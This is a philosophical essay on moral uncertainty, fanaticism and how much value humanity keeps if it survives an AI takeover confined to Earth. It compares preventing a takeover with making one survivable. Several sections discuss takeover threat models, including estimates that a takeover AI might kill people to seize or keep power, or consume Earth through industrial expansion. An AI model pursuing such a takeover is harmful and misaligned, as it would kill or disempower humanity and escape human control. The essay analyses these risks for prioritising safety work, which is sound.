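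Uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem. In Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely he is to deliver, you can name a benefit large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think they should keep the wallet. But it is also sensible to insure a house when the chance of making a claim is well under 1 per cent. Greaves and Ord therefore conclude that any repair to the theory should affect only the most extreme cases.

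They regard the total view's influence as insurance because credence in the total view and its relatives should probably be at least 1 per cent, and because the view's results in the cases they consider aren't repugnant. Most people already think that extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be at worst neutral.

The first reason applies equally to Earth-only survival, but the second does not. In Greaves and Ord's cases, living people would give up a little comfort. At 1 per cent credence in the linear theory, a share of 10^-20 means giving up a secure Earth for a gamble that almost certainly kills everyone. The chance that the theory is true and the gamble also succeeds is about 10^-22, which is much closer to the odds in the mugging than to those in house insurance.

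A low share doesn't require relying on minute probabilities. If a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of the full outcome and the linear theory has 1 per cent credence, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the theory is true and the gamble succeeds. Someone who accepts this gamble puts the share below 0.01. People insure against risks of that size, though the comparison is imperfect, because a premium is a small part of the owner's wealth, while this gamble carries a 99 per cent chance of losing everything that has value on the bounded theory.

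Greaves and Ord find another implication of averaging harder to defend. If a person has any credence above zero in the total and critical-level views, then for any world of very happy people, some far larger world has a higher expected moral value, even though its inhabitants' lives are barely above the person's weighted average of critical levels. Greaves and Ord think this may well be a genuine counterexample to averaging, but one that calls for a limited repair. They also say that rejecting averaging altogether would not be unreasonable.

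### What credence the linear theory deserves

The comparison with insurance works only if the linear theory is a serious possibility. Greaves and Ord say that a "sizeable minority" of theorists support the total view, but this is an informed impression, not a count. Surveys of how many philosophers are consequentialists wouldn't provide one, because consequentialists can accept a ceiling on value and non-consequentialists can believe that a good world twice as large is twice as good. The number of supporters doesn't determine anyone's credence in the view, although it is hard to be 99.9 per cent sure that a large minority of specialists is wrong.

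More accurate figures would matter only to people who reject the common unit. If the unit is one flourishing Earth, raising credence in the linear theory from 1 to 40 per cent lowers the share from 10^-20 to 2.5 × 10^-22, both almost zero. If k is 1, the same change lowers the share from 0.79 to 0.48.

### Theories with higher stakes than the linear theory

If high stakes let the linear theory outweigh bounded ones, theories with still higher stakes should outweigh the linear theory. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, the lie's expected moral value is minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

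The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could accept this result or give such theories at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's mind, not even learning that all his intellectual peers had accepted absolutism after long reflection. An infinitesimal credence seems almost as overconfident. Accepting the result doesn't help either, because any option is infinitely wrong on some conceivable theory and infinitely right on another, so the average is undefined.

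Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts has the same problem. For example, everyone should give some credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. Whatever solves that problem should also solve Doug's, though they think nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. This reply treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, but it gives no reason to trust any particular average, as the test case shows. Suppose credence is almost evenly split between the linear and bounded theories, one flourishing Earth is the common unit, and we add other theories, each with a credence of one in a million.

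| Theory added | Share of Earth-only survival |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^-22 |
| Value grows with the square of the number of flourishing star systems | 10^-38 |
| Humanity's survival is infinitely valuable, whoever controls the universe | 1 |
| Humanity's control of its future is infinitely valuable, and survival without it is worth nothing | 0 |
| Both infinite theories | 0.5 |

Someone might accept the square law if they thought each civilisation gained from every other one it could learn from. The square law lowers the share further, so faster growth alone doesn't help a defender of Earth-only survival, but infinite value can. In the last row, certain survival secures everything that matters on one of the two infinite theories, while a gamble with chance g secures a fraction g of what matters on both, so the two options are equally good when g is 0.5. The linear and bounded theories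 would only break ties, so two theories that the person hardly believes would determine the share.

### Where the domination could stop

Anyone who defends the low share by pointing to high stakes needs a reason to stop at the linear theory, and physics might provide one. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What is the upper limit of value?* that if current physics is roughly right, our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time, and a finite amount of matter has only finitely many arrangements.

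We can then replace infinite priorities with finite ones. Suppose someone prefers one banana to any number of blueberries. The Milky Way's mass would make about 3 × 10^45 blueberries, so valuing a banana at slightly more than that many leads to the same choices. Similarly, someone who ranks humanity's survival above any number of star systems could value it at slightly more than 10^22 of them. With a one-in-a-million credence, that theory would raise the share only to about 2 × 10^-6.

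But this number accounts only for choices between certain outcomes. A person who would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in return for all the stars must value survival at least as much as 10^28 star systems. At a value of 10^28, the same credence raises the share to 0.67. Sandberg and Manheim set a lower limit on the probabilities that matter in a decision, based on the strongest evidence anyone could obtain. The limit is one divided by a number with more than 10^122 digits, so it allows stakes far larger than these. They also concede that any chance that current physics is wrong could bring infinite value back.

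Extreme theories would also lose their influence if credence fell fast enough as stakes rose. MacAskill and colleagues hold that every theory has amplified versions, which rank options the same way but multiply the stakes by any amount. Suppose a person's credence halves with each tenfold increase in stakes. Successive versions then contribute 1, 5, 25, 125 and so on to the average, so it grows without limit. If credence instead falls twentyfold each time, they contribute 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. MacAskill and colleagues would set these credences by intuitions about cases and by changing existing beliefs as little as possible. That makes huge amplifications unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that credence falls fast enough.

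They offer two further ways to let Doug lie. Absolutism might only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, and then a voting rule based on rankings could combine it with other theories. Or absolutism and utilitarianism might treat a lie as equally bad but differ on how good it is to save a life. Saving a life would then be worth infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism, and Doug could lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on that scale was at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. But a defender of the bounded theory can similarly match it with the linear theory at the fifty-billionth star system instead of the first, which makes k about 1.

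A more direct solution is to ignore every theory with a credence below, say, one in a thousand. The linear theory passes this test, none of the added theories in the table does, and the share returns to 2 × 10^-22. Someone using the rule would have to group theories by what they imply for the choice at hand, because otherwise dividing the linear theory into a thousand versions could exclude it. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold between one in a million and one in a hundred gives the same result here. The low share can therefore survive the objection, but defending it this way means conceding that high stakes don't always justify influence.

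### Twenty-two trades

The other complaint concerns the linear theory's own preference for long shots. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates how hard such preferences are to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

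There are only three ways to respond. A timid theory permits refusing one of the trades, however much larger the prize becomes. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. The third response is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Anyone who holds this can't use a share, because a share requires a ranking without circles.

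Bounded theories are timid and the linear theory is reckless. But the reachable universe is finite, so the devil can offer only a limited number of trades. If each trade multiplies the number of flourishing star systems by ten, getting from one system to 10^22 takes only 22 trades.

| Fraction of the chance kept in each trade | Chance of the full outcome after 22 trades | Trades worth accepting on the bounded theory |
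|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.98 | First 3 |
| 99% | 0.80 | First 2 |
| 90% | 0.10 | First 1 |
| 50% | 2 × 10^-7 | None |

On the linear theory, all 22 trades are worth accepting in every row. Anyone who agrees about a given row must give Earth-only survival a share no higher than the figure in its middle column. Someone could therefore accept every 1 per cent sacrifice and still give Earth-only survival a share of 0.80. To be committed to a tiny share, they would have to be willing to halve humanity's chance of survival again and again, which is much less obviously right than accepting the 1 per cent sacrifices.

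Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is still worse than it looks. Imagine a plan with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that in 1 per cent of the successful cases a fault means it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. Each change seems clearly worthwhile. After a thousand changes, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Yet on a timid theory, the original plan might be at least as good.

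Timid theories can also favour long shots. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, historians in a utopia have good evidence of a happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records. If the past was happy, total value is already near its ceiling, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. The better choice may then be one that benefits only a few people, and only if the records were forged.

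Recklessness has its own problems. Under it, a gamble can be better than every result it could produce, so whatever a player won, they would rather play again. It also leads to an obsession with infinite value. Suppose our descendants had the whole reachable universe and were almost sure that infinite value was impossible. If they were reckless, they would use nearly all their resources to search for a way to create infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would continue until they were certain it was impossible. Beckstead and Thomas think a flourishing civilisation might be the best means to both finite and infinite value, so this obsession might not change what we should do now. But it would give us strange reasons for doing it, just as the main reason not to smoke might be to live until someone discovers how to make life infinitely good.

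### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept long shots anyway. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first would certainly save a life. The second studies whether minds could run on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson defends the principle that, for any modest value and any tiny probability, some finite value is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the modest value for certain.

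Most people find this counterintuitive, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1 per cent risk as zero are unlikely to judge a probability of 10^-21 correctly.

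The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that long shots are worthwhile only when repeated many times, and nobody lives long enough for that. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so a policy of taking good long shots can be worthwhile across all their decisions combined. This reply is weaker for Earth-only survival, because humanity could lose this gamble only once. For the reply to work there, many civilisations would have to face similar choices.

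Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has troubling consequences. Anyone who rejects it must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower probability of success in exchange for a better outcome, however much better, and must accept that what is best today can depend on events as remote as those of ancient Egypt. Often they must also reject a ranking of options that they know they would accept if they learned more. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three plausible principles: rankings are never circular, a minimal dominance principle holds, and for any outcome a better and a worse one are possible. But Tarsney's positive argument supports only a weak kind of fanaticism and needs more contentious premises.

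Even Wilkinson's stronger principle doesn't establish the linear theory. Under that principle, some value is large enough to justify a given long shot, but 10^22 star systems may not provide that much. Suppose the value of n flourishing systems is the logarithm of n + 1. This value has no ceiling, so someone maximising its expectation would be fanatical. But it rises so slowly that Earth-only survival would have about 1.4 per cent of the value of 10^22 flourishing systems. That share is still low, but about 10^20 times higher than on the linear theory.

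### Ignoring small chances

A person could keep the linear theory and ignore chances below some threshold. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves explains that this rule is hard to state because any possibility divides into more detailed ones, each with a probability below the threshold, and nobody can ignore them all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem. It ignores the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, the rule ignores a prize when the chance of doing at least that well is below that. The rule is well defined, but near the threshold a tiny difference in probability can decide the choice. Creating 10^80 good lives with a chance just below the threshold would be no better than creating one good life with a chance just above it.

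The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small chances because people with limited time can't be perfectly precise. If they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, he argues, they must be allowed a small margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything.

Suppose we accept a threshold anyway and apply it to the chance that the linear theory is true and the gamble succeeds. If we use one flourishing Earth as the common unit, the shares are roughly as follows.

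| Chances ignored below | Credence 0.5 in the linear theory | Credence 0.01 in the linear theory |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| One in a thousand | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| One in fifty | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The share equals the threshold divided by credence in the linear theory. Once the threshold exceeds that credence, the theory is ignored. Ignoring tiny chances therefore removes the most extreme gambles but leaves Earth-only survival worth very little. To restore a high share, a person must also ignore chances that matter in everyday life, such as the risk of a house fire.

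### Methods that ignore the stakes

A little credence in a reckless theory can make a person reckless even if the theories share no common unit of value. Beckstead and Thomas prove this by assuming that every theory ranks gambles by their expected value on some scale, that the person does so too, and that the person follows the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's scale is a weighted sum of the theories' scales, with every weight above zero. The sum therefore has no upper limit if one of those scales has none.

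The theorem doesn't set the weights, so it doesn't determine the share. For someone with k at 1 and even credence, the share is 0.40, but that person would give up a secure Earth for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^40 star systems, if a universe that large were reachable.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoid the theorem by defending My Favourite Theory, on which a person acts on the theory they find most plausible and ignores the rest. Another approach is to add up the credence in all the theories that favour each option and choose the option most likely to be right. The two approaches agree when there are only two theories but can differ when there are more. In one case in the table, credence in bounded theories is split equally between one that gives Earth-only survival a share of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.5.

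| Method | 40% credence in the linear theory | 60% credence in the linear theory |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, one bounded theory | 0.8 | 10^-22 |
| Most likely to be right, one bounded theory | 0.8 | 10^-22 |
| My Favourite Theory, two bounded theories | 10^-22 | 10^-22 |
| Most likely to be right, two bounded theories | 0.5 | 10^-22 |
| Averaging with k at 1, one bounded theory | 0.48 | 0.32 |
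| Averaging with the common unit, one bounded theory | 2.5 × 10^-22 | 1.7 × 10^-22 |

Under My Favourite Theory, splitting the bounded theory in two lowers the share from 0.8 to 10^-22, even though the person is still 60 per cent sure that some bounded theory is correct. Greaves and Ord point out that someone whose favourite theory has only 10 per cent credence could choose an option that they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. Such a person would also have no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even if those theories were nearly as plausible.

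Choosing the option most likely to be right handles divided theories better. Between certain survival and a gamble, it gives a share equal to the credence-weighted median of the theories' shares, which doesn't change when a theory is split into identical copies. But it still ignores how much is at stake. A person using this method who is 51 per cent sure that an action is slightly better than the alternative, and 49 per cent sure that it is catastrophic, would go ahead. With more than two options, the method can also lead to the circular choices described earlier.

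Neither method prevents fanaticism once the linear theory has majority support. At 60 per cent credence in that theory, a person following either method would give up a secure Earth for a one-in-10^21 chance of the full outcome, despite being 40 per cent sure that this throws away almost everything of value. The methods produce a high share at 40 per cent by excluding the linear theory and a low share at 60 per cent by excluding the bounded one.

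People can be unsure about these methods as well as about moral theories. Greaves calls this the regress problem, and mentions research on whether the answer settles if a person keeps applying methods to the choice between methods. It may not settle here. Someone torn between My Favourite Theory and averaging with the common unit could weigh the two methods by what is at stake, which would make the linear theory dominate again. Or they could follow whichever method they find more plausible, in which case the stakes would not affect the choice. Greaves prefers averaging at both levels, but thinks each person has to judge for themselves how the theories' units compare.

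## Decisions that depend on how much Earth-only survival is worth

At even credence, the share of Earth-only survival is 0.40 if the theories have equal ranges, and 0.02 if they have equal variances and the full outcome gets very little weight. If one flourishing Earth is the common unit, the share is 10^-20 even at 1 per cent credence in the linear theory. Many decisions don't depend on which figure is right, because preventing an AI takeover is worthwhile on all of them. The share matters when people choose between preventing a takeover and making one more survivable.

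### Surviving a takeover or preventing one

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30 per cent. Humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a takeover, but would be confined to Earth. If there is no takeover, it gets the full outcome. Policy A raises the chance of surviving a takeover by 10 percentage points, perhaps by training AI systems to care a little about the people already alive. Policy B cuts the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points.

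With extinction at 0, the full outcome at 1 and Earth-only survival at v, the gains are

A: 0.30 × 0.10 × v = 0.03v

B: 0.001 × (1 − 0.5v)

The 0.5v is there because humanity would have survived half of the takeovers that B prevents. Policy A is better when 0.03v > 0.001 − 0.0005v, or v > 0.001/0.0305, which is about 0.033.

| Share | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.0008 | A, by a factor of 15 |
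| 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.00099 | B, by a factor of 1.7 |
| 10^-20 | 3 × 10^-22 | 0.001 | B, by a factor of 3 × 10^18 |

With a share of 10^-20, B would still be better even if it cut the chance of takeover by only one in 10^21. Critics of the linear theory find it absurd to favor such a long shot. If B cuts the chance of takeover by more than 6 percentage points, it is better whatever the share, because it then prevents more extinctions than A does.

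The verdict at 0.02 is much less secure than the other two. It rests on the assumption that humanity will always make very good use of the universe if it keeps control, which Forethought doubts. If futures without a takeover are worth u on average, the threshold falls to 0.033u, so at a share of 0.02, A is better if u is below about 0.61.

People who survive a takeover might also regain control later. On the linear theory, survival with a 5 per cent chance of eventually getting the full outcome is worth 0.05, enough to make A the better policy. But Forethought thinks it plausible that whoever holds a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker, because of the distances involved and because the defender could threaten to destroy the system's resources. The first division of space might then last indefinitely, so even a 3 per cent chance of recovery looks optimistic.

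For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, A is clearly better than B. If all eight billion survive whenever humanity does, A saves 240 million lives in expectation and B saves 4 million.

All these calculations need a share that comes from averaging, not a switching point from a bargain.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's 2025 notes on fatalities, Greenblatt combined three causes of death to estimate that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation and have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

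| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes the Earth uninhabitable or uses it for materials | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation, including extinction |
| AI wants people dead, or wants to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| Killing people helps AI to take or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation, if industry hasn't already caused extinction |

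Industry kills fewer people in this estimate than one might expect because an AI would give up very little by sparing them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people very slightly might accept that loss.

One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that an agent with some kinds of caring would set aside a small fraction of its resources, however rich it became. Few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. This disagreement resembles the one between linear and bounded theories, but it is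 about what the AI values. An AI that cares only about the total amount of something it can produce has no reason to leave the Earth alone. Greenblatt later raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 to 35 per cent.

These estimates hardly affect the choice between A and B. If humanity survives 75 per cent of takeovers instead of half, the threshold falls from 0.0328 to 0.0325. Greenblatt likewise thinks that lowering one's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90 to 10 per cent "probably shouldn't alter your actions much", because the future would be much worse under AI control even if people survived.

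If humanity has a chance s of surviving an AI takeover, preventing the takeover is worth 1 − s × v, where 1 is the value of a future without a takeover and v is the share of that value that Earth-only survival would keep.

| Share | Worth of preventing a takeover if survival is 10% likely | Worth if survival is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

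At a share of 0.02, the chance of survival makes almost no difference to the value of preventing a takeover. At 0.8, preventing a takeover is worth three times as much if people would probably die as it is if they would probably survive. Someone with a high share therefore has good reason to care about Greenblatt's question, especially when deciding how much effort to put into policies like A.

Soares replied on Twitter that he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point: a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep people as something like zoo animals. He expects that any weak preference an AI had about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping people as they are now wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. Greenblatt also thinks aliens might pay an AI to keep humans alive. Soares considers this too specific to be likely, and expects that most versions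 of it would involve something people would call death. He therefore sees no need for a caveat about survival when explaining the basic danger.

If Earth-only survival is worth 0.02 of what humanity could have had, leaving out the caveat is reasonable, but at 0.4 the omission ignores two-fifths of that value. The comparison with zoo animals also combines the loss of freedom with the loss of other planets. A zoo animal's situation is bad because it lacks freedom, which can be a serious loss on a bounded theory, and not because it lacks other planets.

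### When survival without control is the likely result

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity will probably survive but lose control if AI development continues on its current course. He thinks a superintelligence would have no practical reason to make human lives bad, because it would have no use for humans, whereas factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them. A slight concern for human welfare, perhaps learned from human writing, would be enough for it to keep them alive. Nesov compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us wouldn't want to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

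Commenters questioned whether an AI that cared only weakly about people would keep them alive but confined to Earth, since it would let them die out if it cared slightly less and share power if it cared slightly more. Another commenter pointed out that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about the same share of an AI's wealth as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. One reply was that billionaires face far too many individual causes to fund them all, while humanity as a whole is a single, very noticeable cause.

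Nesov isn't reassured by the prospect that AI might give humanity a small part of the universe within ten years, and uses it to argue for a long pause in AI development. Nesov argues that people could get far more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, until they knew how to build superintelligence safely.

To test this argument, suppose humanity would certainly survive on Earth without a pause, and that a pause would lead either to the full outcome or to extinction from some other cause. By the definition of the share, the pause is better only if its chance of leading to the full outcome is higher than the share. At a share of 0.8, that chance must be above 80 per cent, while at 10^-20 almost any chance is enough. Nesov responds to the worry about other causes of extinction by arguing that nearly all of them over such a period would be man-made, and that a world able to agree on a pause could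 probably deal with those too. This is a reason to expect a high chance of success, which makes the argument more persuasive to people with a high share.

A pause would also lead to more deaths if advanced AI could have cured ageing. Nesov recognises that some people care more about preventing these deaths than about the long future, but suggests that they should then take more interest in cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later.

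*Levels of Doom*, also by Nesov, recommends discussing extinction, disempowerment and a good future under human direction separately. Many people today feel they have little power and are still fine, so they may not see why disempowerment would be bad. Nesov thinks a good future must let people grow into far more capable beings if they wish, with no fixed limit on their importance. Separating the three outcomes also prevents misunderstandings about risk. Someone who expects a 15 per cent chance of extinction and a 75 per cent chance of Earth-only survival could honestly put the chance of "doom" at 15 or 90 per cent.

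### Whether Earth-only survival is an existential catastrophe

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces Bostrom's definition of existential risk to a 2002 paper. The definition covers extinction as well as permanent and drastic losses of potential. Ord's shorter version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Neither wording specifies how much potential must be lost.

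*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) compares several ways to define the term. A definition that covers only extinction would leave out Earth-only survival, permanent dictatorship and other outcomes that worry people who study these risks. Greaves therefore considers a definition that includes any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured as the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. A "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90 per cent or 50 per cent.

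The fraction can refer to the value humanity would actually have achieved or to the value we expected beforehand. With the probabilities from the policy comparison, the future has an expected value of 0.7 + 0.15v before anyone knows whether there will be a takeover. Earth-only survival then counts as an existential catastrophe in the following cases.

| Definition | Earth-only survival counts if the share is below |
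|---|---|
| More than 50% of the full outcome's value lost | 0.50 |
| More than 90% of the full outcome's value lost | 0.10 |
| More than 50% of expected value lost | 0.38 |
| More than 90% of expected value lost | 0.07 |

Earth-only survival is a catastrophe on every row at a share of 0.02 and on none at 0.8. At 0.4, it loses 60 per cent of the full outcome's value but only 47 per cent of the expected value, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. A takeover can also be a catastrophe when survival afterwards is not. At a share of 0.8, a takeover that humanity has an even chance of surviving reduces expected value by 51 per cent, but learning that humanity will certainly survive on Earth leaves expected value only 2 per cent below its original level.

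Greaves shows that talking about potential doesn't avoid these calculations, even though a humanity confined to one planet has obviously lost options. If potential means the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever falls. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that people have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as before, yet the dictatorship should surely count as a catastrophe. If potential instead means what humanity could expect if it always acted in the best way, the definition leaves out disasters that consist of humanity acting badly, such as a permanent dictatorship.

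Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. Whether Earth-only survival drastically reduces humanity's potential then depends on how much value the rest of the universe would have added, which the share measures. A total utilitarian and a defender of the bounded theory can accept the same definition and agree on all the facts, yet disagree about whether the reduction is drastic.

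Bostrom's wording also refers to intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. Greaves notes that replacing humans with other beings need not be a catastrophe if the replacements have what makes humans morally important. So Earth-only survival might not count as a catastrophe if the AI filled the stars with good lives, but the test case excludes that possibility.

We could avoid using the share by listing permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a future in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without a sudden takeover. They argue that even if quality of life never fell below today's level, humanity would have lost an enormous amount of potential because it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. This definition makes classification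 easy, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcome is, so we can't use it to choose between A and B.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. If they are right, people might not stay comfortable. Policy A would then have to do more than keep them alive through the takeover, because the share is based on the assumption that they go on living well.

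### Futures between near-best and near-worthless

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, gives the name Dichotomy to the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If this were true, deciding whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe would be enough for most purposes. People have used Dichotomy to support Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

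Forethought gives an example of how Maxipok can fail. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make every later period 5 per cent worse. If survival without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing it.

Maxipok can also go wrong in choosing between A and B. Suppose the share is 0.4 and losing half the value counts as a catastrophe. Earth-only survival is then a catastrophe, so A doesn't lower the risk of one, and Maxipok favours B, although A does 15 times as much good. If the share is instead 0.02 and only extinction counts as a catastrophe, Maxipok favours A, although B does more good.

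Forethought considers three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will improve until it is nearly ideal. Forethought replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Even if this defence succeeded, Earth-only survival would not be nearly ideal on the linear theory, because a morally perfect humanity would still have only one planet.

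Another defence is that value has a low ceiling, so almost any surviving civilisation, including one confined to Earth, gets close to it. This depends on the kind of bounded theory that Forethought finds implausible.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others, so a future that misses it is almost worthless. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But our senses respond less and less to each increase in light or sound, and pleasure may work similarly. Forethought is undecided about the claim. If it is true, a share of 0.8 may be far too high even on the bounded theory. Suppose the test case's curve counts star systems put to the best possible use, and people on Earth achieve a thousandth of what one such system would. The share is then 0.001/0.251, or about 0.004,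 which is low enough to favour B.

Moral uncertainty also tends to give outcomes intermediate values. If one theory puts an outcome near the top and another near the bottom, the average may be in between, as it is when k is 1. Forethought acknowledges an exception when far more is at stake on one of the theories, as is the case with the common unit.

Even then, there are more than two kinds of future, because several parties could divide the universe. On the linear theory, a future in which people with good values control a tenth of the stars is worth about a tenth of the full outcome. Someone who thinks Earth-only survival is almost worthless could therefore try to get humanity more than the Earth, as a third option besides A and B. If humanity got 0.67 per cent of the stars in every takeover it survived, and used them well, the gain on the linear theory would be 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.0067, or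 0.001, the same as from B. Nesov thinks any chance of getting a larger portion would come early, before AI systems had an overwhelming advantage over people.
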